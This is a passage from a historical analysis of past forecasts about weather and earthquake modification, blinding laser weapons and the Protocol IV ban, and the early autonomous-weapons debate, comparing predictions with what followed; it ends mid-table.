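St. Amand and MacDonald were therefore right that seeding can produce precipitation, and MacDonald's 1968 figure of 10 to 15 per cent falls within the current range. But both were more certain than their evidence justified. MacDonald expected effective cloud modification by 1983, and if "effective" means having a measurable result, his forecast was more than thirty years too early. His idea of causing a drought 1,000 miles downwind has held up less well. Some studies of areas outside the seeding target find slightly more precipitation and others slightly less, so nobody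 knows the direction of the effect. Herder's claim that states could already change the weather on a large scale in 1975 was clearly an overestimate.

### Earthquakes

MacDonald was right that pumping fluid underground can cause earthquakes. Friction holds a fault shut because the surrounding rock presses its two sides together. Water in the fault pushes the sides apart and so weakens the grip. In the simplest model, the fault slips when

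τ > μ(σ − p)

where τ is the stress pushing the two sides past each other, μ is the friction coefficient, σ is the pressure of the rock and p is the pressure of the water. Suppose σ is 100 megapascals, p is 40 and μ is 0.6. The fault then holds against any τ up to 36. If movements in the earth's crust have already built τ up to 35, engineers who raise the water pressure by only 2 megapascals lower the limit to 34.8, and the fault slips.

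Almost all the earthquake's energy comes from strain already stored in the fault, so a pump can set off an earthquake that releases far more energy than the pump supplies. This also means the pump's operators can't control how big the earthquake will be. They can't put strain into a fault that lacks it, and they rarely know how close a fault is to slipping.

The closest anyone has come to controlling earthquakes was before the treaty. From 1969 to 1973, government scientists at the Rangely oil field in Colorado started and stopped small earthquakes by raising and lowering the water pressure underground. Since then, industry has caused earthquakes by accident. Oil and gas companies in Oklahoma pumped so much waste water underground that the number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from one or two a year to about 900 in 2015. The largest, in 2016, reached magnitude 5.8. In November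 2017, an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 injured dozens of people in Pohang, South Korea, about two months after engineers at a geothermal project had last pumped water into the ground. A government-appointed panel of experts blamed the project.

Martin objected in 1975 that an attacker using earthquake weapons would have to work at the site, and that objection still holds. Even then, the earthquake might come on the wrong day or be too small to matter. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases about a thousand times as much energy as Oklahoma's largest. St. Amand's forecast of no progress before 2000 needs qualifying because researchers at Rangely had already shown some control over small earthquakes when he made it. MacDonald was right about triggering but overestimated how much control better understanding would bring.

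### Cooling the planet

Climate modification is the one technology in this field that the sceptics of the 1970s may have underestimated. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested cooling the earth by burning sulphur in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Burning sulphur produces sulphur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets there that reflect some sunlight back into space. Rain does not wash them out, so they last a year or two. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was a natural test of the principle. It put roughly 15 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius the following year.

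To imitate the volcano, a government would need a fleet of aircraft able to carry heavy loads to an altitude of about 20 kilometres, and would have to keep flying them every year. Nobody has such a fleet, but building one would take money and ordinary engineering more than new science. Published estimates put the cost at billions of dollars a year, which a large state could afford. Many scientists therefore consider the method technically plausible, though they are much less sure how it would affect rainfall in particular regions.

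No government has tried solar geoengineering on a scale that could change temperatures. Harvard researchers abandoned a small outdoor experiment in 2024 without releasing any particles, while an American start-up has launched balloons carrying tiny amounts of sulphur dioxide. GAO (2026) examined how the US government oversees weather modification, including solar geoengineering. According to Grist, the report found oversight so weak that a harmful, unauthorised operation could go largely unmonitored.

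MacDonald thought people would eventually be able to change the climate, and he now looks right about what they could build. Herder's claim that they already could was wrong, since in 1975 no state had the aircraft or had tested the method. The method would make a poor weapon, because winds spread the droplets around the globe and the attacker's own country would cool too. St. Amand thought most environmental weapons very unlikely within a century, a period that runs until 2074. He was talking about weapons, and his forecast may prove too pessimistic if it is extended to climate control of any kind.

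### Did the treaty stop anything?

ENMOD is unlikely to be the reason that nobody has weather weapons, so these overestimates were probably not sound forecasts that a ban prevented from coming true. Stormfury seeded its last hurricane in 1971, Popeye ended in 1972, and the Pentagon reported in 1974 that it had almost nothing else. States began signing the treaty only in 1977.

Under the treaty, a government that wanted a rainmaking weapon could also have developed most of it in a civil programme. GAO counted 39 countries that seeded clouds or did related research between 2020 and 2024. China reportedly spent $2 billion on weather modification from 2014 to 2021, and in 2020 it announced that it would be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025. China joined ENMOD only in 2005, and France, which seeds clouds to suppress hail, has never joined. None of this work has produced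 a way to direct regional weather. *River in the Sky* (Price 2026) describes China's most ambitious scheme, a permanent corridor of seeded clouds, as doomed.

A reasonable objection is that the treaty may have helped to reduce research funding by removing the military customer. American spending on weather modification research fell from $20 million a year in the late 1970s to less than $500,000 in 1999. Garstang blames extravagant claims and the failure to show results, and GAO likewise says that inconclusive results led the government to cut funding by the 1980s. Spending peaked at about the time the United States signed the treaty, so the treaty did not drive funders away at once. It may still have mattered later, since an army free to use the weapon might have kept funding research after civil agencies lost interest. But China's spending suggests that more money would not have changed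 the result much.

Armies have also made little use of what the treaty arguably allows. GAO describes the treaty as prohibiting the hostile use of cloud seeding, but a general could argue that a few days of local rainmaking fall below the thresholds in Article I. There is no good evidence that any state has tried cloud seeding in war since Popeye. A state might have done so secretly, as the United States did for years, but an effect as small as SNOWIE's would have almost no military use, even if the victim never noticed it.

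The counterfactual problem is therefore smaller here than in the other debates, at least for rain, hurricanes and earthquakes, because people kept testing the same physics for almost fifty years after the ban. It is larger for the tsunamis that MacDonald and Herder imagined, since nobody has had a peaceful reason to try to make one. It also remains for stratospheric cooling, because ENMOD does not forbid peaceful use but other pressures have held people back. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that the United States has not joined, called for a halt to climate engineering, except for small experiments. The request is not binding, and nobody knows how much more governments would have tried without it.

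## Blinding lasers: the forecasts of 1986–1995 and what followed

Unlike storms or earthquakes, laser beams could be aimed, and by the mid-1980s armies had used them for years to measure distances and guide bombs. Building a laser that blinded soldiers required no scientific breakthrough. The debate over a ban was mainly about whether any army would choose to build such a weapon, how widely it would spread, and whether it could dazzle people for a few minutes without blinding them permanently.

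### How a weak beam destroys a retina

One pulse from a military rangefinder may carry a hundredth of a joule, about the energy needed to lift a one-gram paper clip by a metre. It would not mark the skin, but the eye concentrates it:

1. Light with a wavelength of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres, which includes visible light and the nearest part of the infrared, passes straight through the front of the eye.
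2. The lens focuses the beam on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Light that enters a pupil 7 millimetres wide, as pupils are in the dark, can converge on a spot about 20 micrometres across. The spot is 350 times narrower than the pupil, so the light there is about 120,000 times as intense.
3. The retina absorbs the light and burns. A very short pulse also produces a shock wave that can burst blood vessels, and the blood may spread through the eye and block its vision.
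4. The burnt cells do not grow back. If the person was looking at the laser, the burn is in the small central area that people use for reading and recognising faces.

Blinking does not protect the eye, because a blink takes about a quarter of a second and the laser pulse ends within billionths of a second. Many military lasers also use infrared light, which people cannot see. Binoculars make the injury worse, because a front lens 50 millimetres wide can send about 50 times as much light into the eye as would enter a 7-millimetre pupil without them.

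The December 1990 army memo in the US Department of Defense's *Laser Injuries* (1996) describes two milder effects of weaker light. Glare, like that from oncoming headlights at night, makes it hard to see anything near the laser and stops when the beam does. Flash blindness is a lingering after-image, like the one a camera flash leaves. A dazzler is a laser meant to cause one of these effects instead of permanent injury.

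The difficulty is that the dose depends on distance. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and well away from the source its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a person at 100 metres receives light nine times as intense as a person at 300 metres. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, concluded that any laser able to blind someone temporarily at one distance will blind them permanently at a shorter one. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and took part in the negotiations she describes.

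### From indifference to a draft treaty, 1986–1995

According to Arkin's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected. Most of the others barely discussed the proposal because they thought the weapons were "science-fiction". They had heard of President Ronald Reagan's plan to put lasers in space, but not of work on lasers for the battlefield. In November 1987, Sweden told the United Nations that countries could already manufacture a laser to permanently blind soldiers, but met the same indifference.

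Sweden was right about what countries could build, and intelligence agencies went further, predicting that blinding lasers would be deployed. In a September 1987 report quoted in Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters*, the CIA forecast "with high confidence" that the Soviet Union would field dedicated blinding lasers "in the coming years". It expected them to injure eyes severely from several kilometres away, and thought unprotected Western soldiers would probably suffer many eye casualties. A US Navy panel reached a similar view in April 1988 and called for protection against a growing threat (The Black Vault, *Report of the Naval Research Advisory Committee Panel on Laser Eye Protection*).

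These warnings did not lead the United States to support a ban. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, condemned the possible Soviet weapons, but American military lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. They argued, among other things, that being blinded is better for a soldier than being killed.

The ICRC started watching the military press for signs that the weapons were real, then held four meetings of experts:

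- In June 1989, specialists in lasers, eyes, psychology and law discussed whether anybody was likely to manufacture blinding lasers on any scale.
- In mid-1990, a smaller group studied the technology and the injuries in detail.
- In November 1990, doctors compared blindness with other war wounds. Their figures showed that about 60 per cent of the wounded recover completely and about one in ten is permanently disabled.
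- In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries considered the law. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but most wanted a new protocol to the CCW, the 1980 convention on particular weapons.

The experts also warned that the weapons would spread quickly because they were small arms. Many governments still saw no urgency. An opportunity to regulate the weapons came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW. The conference was meant to tighten the rules on landmines, and Sweden had to press hard to keep the agenda open to other topics. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a laser protocol at the preparatory meetings. Only the United States opposed any laser protocol.

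### The ICRC's claims and the American record

During this campaign the ICRC wrote a question-and-answer paper for sceptical officials, ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*. It has no date, but its references to past and future meetings place it between August 1994 and September 1995. One of the questions was whether blinding lasers were futuristic weapons of little concern for many years. The ICRC said no, and made these claims:

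- **Manufacture.** Specialist magazines reported that full-scale manufacture could begin in the mid-1990s, with deployment soon afterwards.
- **Spread.** Once industrialised countries made laser rifles on a large scale, their proliferation would be "virtually certain", since laser technology was already widely available and easy to copy.
- **Terrorism.** The weapons were likely to become popular with terrorists and criminals, because they would be small and easy to hide.
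- **Protection.** Experts had tried for years to develop goggles and failed. Goggles block known wavelengths, but even a portable laser could switch between several in under a second, and goggles that stopped them all would leave the wearer unable to see.
- **Dazzling.** The energy needed for flash blindness was so close to the energy that blinds for life that deliberate flash blinding was "virtually impossible in the theatre of war".

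The ICRC took the first claim from the trade press, which was unreliable. The ICRC also repeated a magazine's February 1993 report that 1,100 anti-personnel lasers had gone into field tests. Later accounts suggest there were far fewer. Only two units of the Dazer, one of the best known American models, existed in 1995.

The fullest evidence about American weapons came from Human Rights Watch, another supporter of a ban. Its May 1995 report described at least ten American programmes, most of them unknown to the public and to most of Congress (Human Rights Watch 1995). Its second report, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), appeared that September. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding a single system. No other country was thought to have reached full-scale production either.

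After interviewing people in the American programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that laser weapons had very limited military use. In a major battle, long-range guided weapons did most of the same tasks better. Unlike a rifleman, who can usually see whether a shot has hit, a laser operator can't easily tell whether the beam has struck an eye or how far it missed by. The operator apparently had to line the laser up precisely with a sniper's sight to disable it. The US Army admitted in July 1995 that it had still not worked out tactics for using them.

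Human Rights Watch nevertheless warned of "rapid and widespread proliferation" to governments, guerrillas and terrorists. A weapon that adds little to an army with guided missiles may still appeal to a group without them. But Human Rights Watch also reported that weight and cost still limited the technology, which made rapid spread less likely in the near term.

### The two weapons that changed officials' minds

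In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco's sales leaflet advertised it as able to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The company claimed that it could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eye of someone using a seven-power sight at up to five kilometres. It also claimed that the device could cause flash blindness at ten kilometres. With its tripod it weighed 33 kilograms, too heavy to use like a rifle.

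The American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was closer to one. It fitted on an M16 rifle, and the army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Its official targets were optical devices such as gun sights, but a beam entering ordinary binoculars leaves the glass undamaged and injures the eye behind it. The army planned to buy about 2,500 units at $85,000 to $100,000 each.

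Doswald-Beck writes that these two weapons ended the indifference of many ministries, which had still believed that such developments were far off and might never come. The weapons were about to go on sale, and they persuaded officials in a few months, after nearly a decade of forecasts had failed to.

The American government reversed its position that summer. Human Rights Watch's May report prompted a high-level Pentagon review, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July. On 1 September Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and announced support for a treaty. The army had signed a contract for the first LCMS units the day before and intended to continue, arguing that it had designed the LCMS to attack optics.

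The Pentagon announced the end of the LCMS at a briefing on 12 October 1995, according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995), an Associated Press story printed the next day. Doswald-Beck dates the briefing to 12 October 1996, which must be a slip, because her article came out in June 1996. John White, the deputy defence secretary, had given the army the order to stop on 5 October 1995, while the treaty talks were still going on and on the same day that delegates in Vienna settled the wording. A 1996 date would make the cancellation look like compliance with a finished treaty.

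The army had built none of the units under the contract. The Associated Press and Arkin both describe a contract for 20 lasers at $12 million, while Human Rights Watch reported 50 lasers and 25 training units for $16.8 million.

### What Protocol IV prohibits

The Vienna conference opened on 25 September 1995 and failed to agree on landmines, but it adopted Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, on 13 October. Ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the laser talks, had allotted only four half-days to them. Delegates spent much of that time on three disputes.

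The first was about which lasers counted as blinding weapons. The American draft covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The French delegation took this to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The Americans said the phrase also covered lasers for which blinding was only one of several functions, and the ICRC persuaded them to write this into the text. Article 1 therefore bans the use of lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". It also forbids states to transfer them to anyone.

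Delegates also disagreed over how to stop soldiers from blinding people with other lasers. Britain and the United States feared that a soldier whose rangefinder accidentally blinded someone might face a war crimes charge. Germany answered that delegates should worry about the people who might be blinded, not about potential war criminals. The compromise in Article 2 puts the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid blinding people.

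The third dispute was over the definition of blindness. Some delegations wanted a numerical limit, and one said its weapons designers needed it. The protocol sets the limit at vision worse than 20/200, meaning a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. John Marshall, an eye specialist the ICRC brought to Vienna, objected that this scale was made for blurred vision, as with cataracts, whereas a laser destroys part of the retina. The delegates kept the number but added a description of a disabling and irreversible loss of sight.

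The protocol has two large gaps. It does not ban production, because four states argued that a production ban would require inspections and the conference had no time to negotiate them. It also protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Article 3 exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. Arkin concluded that, read literally, the protocol prohibited only lasers aimed at the naked eye. Doswald-Beck disagreed, arguing that blinding someone through binoculars is the direct effect of such an attack and cannot be called incidental. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, and campaigners against autonomous weapons later cited it as a precedent.

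### How the forecasts turned out

The ICRC's forecast that blinding lasers would be manufactured by the mid-1990s was about right. In 1995 one company was advertising a blinding laser and another had a contract to produce a laser that could blind. Deployment did not follow, but governments had intervened by then, so nobody can say whether the ICRC's forecast of deployment was also right when it was made.

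The CIA's 1987 forecast was an overestimate. The Soviet Union built several vehicles with laser weapons but had not fielded them in significant numbers when it collapsed in 1991. American intelligence forecasters were more cautious in a July 1996 report, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998). They judged that "Global proliferation of laser weapons is a real possibility" and named Russia as the leader in blinding lasers.

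The ICRC predicted that blinding lasers would spread if industrialised countries produced them on a large scale. No country mass-produced blinding rifles, so the prediction was never tested. The underlying technology did spread, and faster than anyone in the debate described. By 2010 anyone could order a one-watt hand-held laser online for about $200. It was a thousand times as powerful as a lecture pointer and could injure an eye at close range. American pilots reported 13,304 laser strikes on aircraft in 2023, mostly by people on the ground with cheap pointers. These strikes usually cause glare, which is dangerous during a landing, but they rarely injure the pilot's eyes.

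The ICRC overestimated terrorists' interest in laser weapons. Once cheap lasers were available, terrorists no longer needed to copy a military weapon, but they still prefer guns and bombs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly planned to attack a police building with a vehicle-mounted laser in 1995, but it killed people with sarin gas instead. Between January and July 2018, American military pilots in the Middle East reported more than 350 laser illuminations, many of them probably by insurgents, and none caused permanent injury.

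The ICRC was about right on goggles. Eyewear that blocks particular wavelengths works and was already in use. Britain, for example, issued it to armoured vehicle crews in the 1991 Gulf War. But nobody has produced a pair that blocks every dangerous wavelength and still lets the wearer see. In 1990 the US Department of Defense was also advising soldiers to squint and to use only one eye. That year, medical experts estimated that lasers would damage the sight of 25 to 50 per cent of unprotected soldiers in a battle. No army has faced enough lasers in a war to test this estimate.

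The claim about dazzling was too pessimistic. Human Rights Watch complained in 1998 of an "explosion" of dazzler programmes, which it feared were blinding weapons in disguise. From 2006 American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to warn drivers who approached checkpoints too fast. These devices work mostly by glare, which needs much less light than the flash blindness the ICRC had in mind. But the ICRC's readers wanted to know whether soldiers could use a laser to impair sight temporarily, and soldiers have done so routinely.

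Dazzlers have also hurt people. Physics Today's *GIs blinded, hospitalized by laser ‘friendly fire’* (2009) relays an American report that one unit in Iraq had 12 incidents with green lasers in a few months, involving 14 soldiers. One soldier lost the sight in one eye, and three had to leave the country for treatment. Misused dazzlers were a possible cause. The US military investigated its major laser incidents in Iraq and attributed none to the enemy. In Afghanistan, by contrast, Smythe's air force article *Warning* reported rising numbers of eye injuries from both friendly and enemy lasers. Some later dazzlers measure the distance to the target and cut their power when a person is too close. The ICRC was therefore right that the margin for error is small, but it underestimated how well engineers and soldiers could manage it.

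Military lasers have also caused trouble outside the wars. On 24 October 1998 a laser injured the pilot and a crewman of an American helicopter in Bosnia. According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) and another department briefing two days later, the injuries were minor and investigators never identified the source, though they doubted that it was a toy. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding some Philippine crew members with a green laser. Such incidents fall below the protocol's threshold if the victims recover, and the operator's intent is hard to prove.

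Lasers powerful enough to destroy machinery took much longer to develop than lasers that could harm an eye. According to Laser Wars, Israel became the first country known to have formally deployed a fully proven laser for air defence at the end of December 2025, although the US Army had kept some laser weapons overseas for years. These systems burn through drones and rockets, and could blind a person in the beam's path, but they are not designed to blind people, and Protocol IV permits them.

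### Had armies already blinded people with lasers?

Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had used on the battlefield. But states banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had used them in battle. It is also uncertain whether anyone had used blinding lasers in battle by 1995.

Britain, a member of NATO, had already taken a laser weapon to war by 1986, when most states dismissed such weapons as science fiction. In the early 1980s the navy fitted warships with the Laser Dazzle Sight, which was meant to make attacking pilots turn away. The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, told Margaret Thatcher in a secret letter of January 1983, which the government released in 2013, that the navy had sent the weapon to the South Atlantic during the Falklands War of 1982 but had not used it in action. Human Rights Watch, however, repeated reports that it had disturbed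 pilots' vision during the war. In January 1995 ministers told Parliament only that Britain had investigated dazzling in 1983 and tested one system, an account that was at best incomplete.

The most serious allegation is that Iraqi lasers injured the eyes of Iranian soldiers during the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Personnel Lasers* reproduces a text that gives the number of injured soldiers as "over 4000", describes the cases as documented, and infers from the number that Iraq used some lasers deliberately to cause casualties. If the number is correct, lasers had harmed thousands of people before the ICRC held its first meeting.

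There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 4,000. It reportedly comes from a CIA document of June 1997, whose origin is hard to establish. Much of the document's text matches an American military medical intelligence report of August 1990, which does not contain the figure. According to the document, rangefinders on Iraqi tanks most probably caused the burns, and a report that Iraq fielded lasers as weapons against people is unconfirmed. The American medical analysts thought it "highly probable" that laser injuries had occurred in the war, which is credible.

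The evidence from other wars is similar. The CIA's 1987 report lists two occasions when Soviet troops allegedly blinded people with lasers, in 1969 clashes with China and later in Afghanistan, but censors removed the details. A former Soviet soldier said that his reconnaissance vehicle in Afghanistan carried a laser that "merely blinded" people. The military historian David Isby thought the Soviet army had probably used ordinary rangefinders to blind at least one Afghan fighter. In the Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the vision in his left eye.

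In nearly all of these cases, the likely cause was equipment that armies had bought for another purpose. Both sides in the debate of 1986–1995 talked mostly about when a weapon designed to blind would arrive, although rangefinders that could already cause these injuries were in service in large numbers. Article 1 of the protocol does not cover the rangefinders because they were not designed to blind. Armies may therefore have blinded many people even if none had used a blinding weapon as the protocol defines it.

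### The ban or low usefulness?

More than thirty years after the protocol, no army is known to equip its troops with lasers designed to blind. Supporters of arms control credit the ban. Sceptics reply that the weapon was never much use, so states gave up nothing by banning it.

The sceptics' best evidence dates from before 1995. The US Army became interested in laser weapons in the early 1970s and still had none in regular service two decades later. It sent prototypes of two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War and brought them home unused. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained the change of policy in 1995 by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. On this account, the weapon's low usefulness helped to cause both its ban and its absence.

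But some in the military did want it. The Marine Corps ranked a laser weapon fourteenth among 29 kinds of equipment it needed for close combat. The army gave up the LCMS only under orders, and its vice chief of staff, General Ronald Griffith, wrote to White that the programme was "fully consistent" with policy and the law of war. The unused lasers in the Gulf are also ambiguous evidence, because commanders there worried about the dangers and had no policy on when to fire them. In Somalia, in early 1995, General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to dazzle people with the experimental lasers they had brought. Moral and legal doubts were already limiting the weapon's use before any treaty restricted it.

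The actions of other states provide only limited evidence. Norinco apparently withdrew the ZM-87 from the market after China accepted the protocol. North Korea has never joined the CCW, and American officials suspected that it had aimed a ZM-87 at two of their helicopters in 2003, without injuring the crews. Such countries could have built blinding lasers in quantity but seem not to have, which suggests that they did not value them highly. They may also have been waiting for a richer country to develop a good model to copy.

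The technical objections have weakened since 1995. Lasers have become lighter and cheaper, and armies now own many dazzlers. Since about 2020 the US Navy has fitted lasers to several destroyers to disable drones' cameras. An army could now develop a portable blinding laser without much research, so feasibility no longer explains why armies don't have them. Either the ban and the disgust behind it still deter armies, or soldiers with rifles see no need for such a weapon.

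Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006) summarises a newspaper article that argued that the protocol had no rules for checking compliance and had not stopped the United States from developing blinding weapons. The first point is correct, but the second depends on counting dazzlers as blinding weapons. By contrast, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* reports that the ban on anti-personnel lasers had slowed or redirected work on lasers meant for use against enemy sensors. This is some of the better evidence that the ban itself had an effect, because armies had a use for anti-sensor lasers and the protocol allowed them.

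The ban most plausibly stopped a small purchase. The army's planned 2,500 LCMS units were about one for every 200 of its active soldiers, and without the 1995 campaign it would probably have had many of them by the early 2000s. The plan was so modest, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders could cancel it without losing much, because the weapon was not very useful. It is impossible to tell whether the American example would then have led to the worldwide spread that the ICRC feared, because the purchase never went ahead.

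## Autonomous weapons: forecasts made between 2012 and 2019

Campaigners took the laser protocol as a model for a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. From 2012 they argued with governments over whether such weapons already existed, how soon they would arrive if not, and whether a machine could ever obey the laws of war.

### How a loitering munition finds its target

A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then dives into it and explodes. Most models send video to an operator, who picks the target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, needs no operator after launch, because it hunts radars and can recognise them by their signals:

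1. Before launch, the crew loads a library of enemy radar signals and sets an area to search.
2. A rocket booster throws the Harpy out of a container on a truck. A small propeller engine then takes it to the area.
3. It circles there for up to a few hours while a receiver in its nose picks up radar signals.
4. If a signal matches the library, the Harpy steers towards the source, dives and explodes.
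5. If the radar switches off in time, the Harpy can break off the dive and go on searching. If it finds nothing before its fuel runs low, it destroys itself.

The Harpy's crew chooses the type of target, the area and the time, but not the particular radar, and may not know whether there is one. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the policy, counts the Harpy as fully autonomous. One can argue in response that the crew selected the target when it loaded the target library.

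Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, classed the Harpy, armed sentry robots and experimental combat aircraft as precursors to autonomous weapons, on the grounds that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all of them. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of the Harpy, which looks for radar signals and then destroys the target. The classification makes more sense if the concern is machines that select people as targets.

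The British definition was far stricter. A doctrine note on unmanned aircraft (UK Ministry of Defence, 2011) defined a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction" and grasp a situation as well as a human does. A machine that followed rules, however complicated, counted as automated. Autonomous weapons had therefore arguably existed for more than twenty years by 2012 under the Pentagon's definition, but might never exist under the British one.

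### The campaigners' dates

Human Rights Watch reported in *Losing Humanity* (November 2012) that some military and robotics experts thought fully autonomous weapons could be developed "within 20 to 30 years", or between 2032 and 2042. In June 2013, the Labour MP Nia Griffith told the House of Commons that nobody had yet deployed one. She wanted urgent action before further investment made a race towards killer robots "impossible to stop" (Parallel Parliament, 2013).

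In July 2015, AI researchers predicted a much shorter timeline in an open letter. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on risks from powerful technologies, released the letter at a conference on artificial intelligence. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reprints its main claim, that deploying autonomous weapons was "practically if not legally — feasible within years, not decades". The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories who drew the most attention, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in Fortune's report (2015), were not AI researchers.

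The letter is easier to check than most warnings because it gave an example: armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions. The signatories claimed only that deployment would be feasible, not that armies would deploy the weapons. They made stronger claims about the weapons' spread, expecting them to need no costly or rare materials, to reach the black market and to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

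By November 2015 Human Rights Watch had shortened its own forecast. *Precedent for Preemption*, its memorandum for diplomats, described the technology as "years, not decades, away". That most naturally means some time in the 2020s, whereas its forecast three years earlier had been 2032 at the earliest. The press release (Human Rights Watch, 2015) attributed the new prediction to AI experts, roboticists and other scientists, so the prediction adds little independent support to the letter.

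The phrase "years, not decades" sets no exact deadline. Read literally, it allows any date up to 2035, but a diplomat who heard it in 2015 would probably have expected the weapons within about ten years.

### The British dates

British forecasts moved the other way. In the 2011 note, the UK Ministry of Defence reported a consensus that artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, was "more than 5 years and less than 15 years" away, or between 2016 and 2026, though some estimates were much later. The note was inconsistent. In one passage, the ministry called true artificial intelligence "unlikely before the next 2 epochs", which seems to mean not before 2021, since an epoch was five years and the first began in 2011. In another, it apparently expected civilian companies to make early breakthroughs by 2020.

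The ministry was much more confident that the weapon itself was feasible. It said that once an unmanned aircraft could search an area and report a target, letting it fire without human approval would be "only a small technical step". It considered some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" against targets that stood out clearly from their surroundings. It cited two British missiles as evidence, Brimstone, which finds tanks with its own radar, and ALARM, which could hang from a parachute until an enemy radar switched on. It thought the hard part was obeying the law in a crowded city, and that this would probably require artificial intelligence.

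Human Rights Watch cited the range of 5 to 15 years as evidence that fully autonomous weapons might be close. But the ministry was estimating when machines would think like people, and a weapon can select a target and fire without that ability. Human Rights Watch also said the ministry had forecast fully autonomous swarms by 2025. That date seems to come from a chart in the note based on a US Air Force laboratory's scale, which used a different definition of autonomy.

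Later British statements were more dismissive. In May 2015 the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, wrote to campaigners that a fully autonomous weapon able to meet all of Britain's targeting rules was beyond current technology and "beyond even that envisaged for the future". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, quoted the letter in *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016). In its 2017 doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to "for many years, if at all".

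A change of definition does not explain this, because the 2017 doctrine kept the 2011 wording almost unchanged. AI had also improved quickly in between, especially at recognising images. But the politics had changed. In 2011 governments had not yet begun to discuss a treaty, and by 2017 Britain was opposing one, which is a reason to give the earlier estimate more weight. In 2018 a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition was out of step with most other governments' definitions.

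### Governments that called a ban premature

Many governments made the same case. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) collects the positions of 97 countries. Israel, which makes the Harpy, said in November 2013 that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist currently". Sweden said in 2014 that it could not foresee a weapon operating without any human control or oversight in the near future. Turkey called the issue "still hypothetical" in April 2016. Australia and South Korea described a ban or treaty talks as premature in 2018, and the United States and Russia did so in August 2019.

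Russia objected most bluntly, telling the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017 that "the lack of working samples" remained the main problem in the discussion, according to Defense One (2017). In 1899, Mahan had made the same objection to banning gas shells. In a working paper, the Russian Federation (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality".

Britain also argued that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define", as Tobias Ellwood, a Foreign Office minister, wrote to Article 36 in May 2016. He had a point, since delegates disagreed about whether a ban would include highly automated weapons already in service, but Britain's own definition added to the confusion.

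Supporters of a ban also said that the weapons did not exist. Mexico, for example, called its proposal preventive for that reason. A treaty against the Harpy would have required armies to give up a weapon they had bought, whereas a treaty against future weapons seemed to require no such sacrifice yet. Opponents could argue for waiting on the grounds that the weapons did not exist. Both sides therefore had a reason to define the weapon as something not yet built.

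Goose (2015), in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event*, reported that the United States and Israel were the only states at that April's talks to say explicitly that they might acquire autonomous weapons. The United States was therefore not relying on the argument that such weapons were remote. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's work on arms, wanted a treaty banning their development, production and use. Human Rights Watch (2013) had described the Pentagon's 2012 policy as in effect the world's first moratorium, because for up to ten years it generally allowed only non-lethal autonomous systems, but senior officials could waive it. Ten years was also a routine limit on Pentagon directives, so it is not evidence of when officials expected the weapons to be feasible.

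The main claims about timing, with the dates they imply, were these:

| Source | What it forecast | Wording | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Human-like artificial intelligence | "more than 5 years and less than 15 years" | 2016–2026 |
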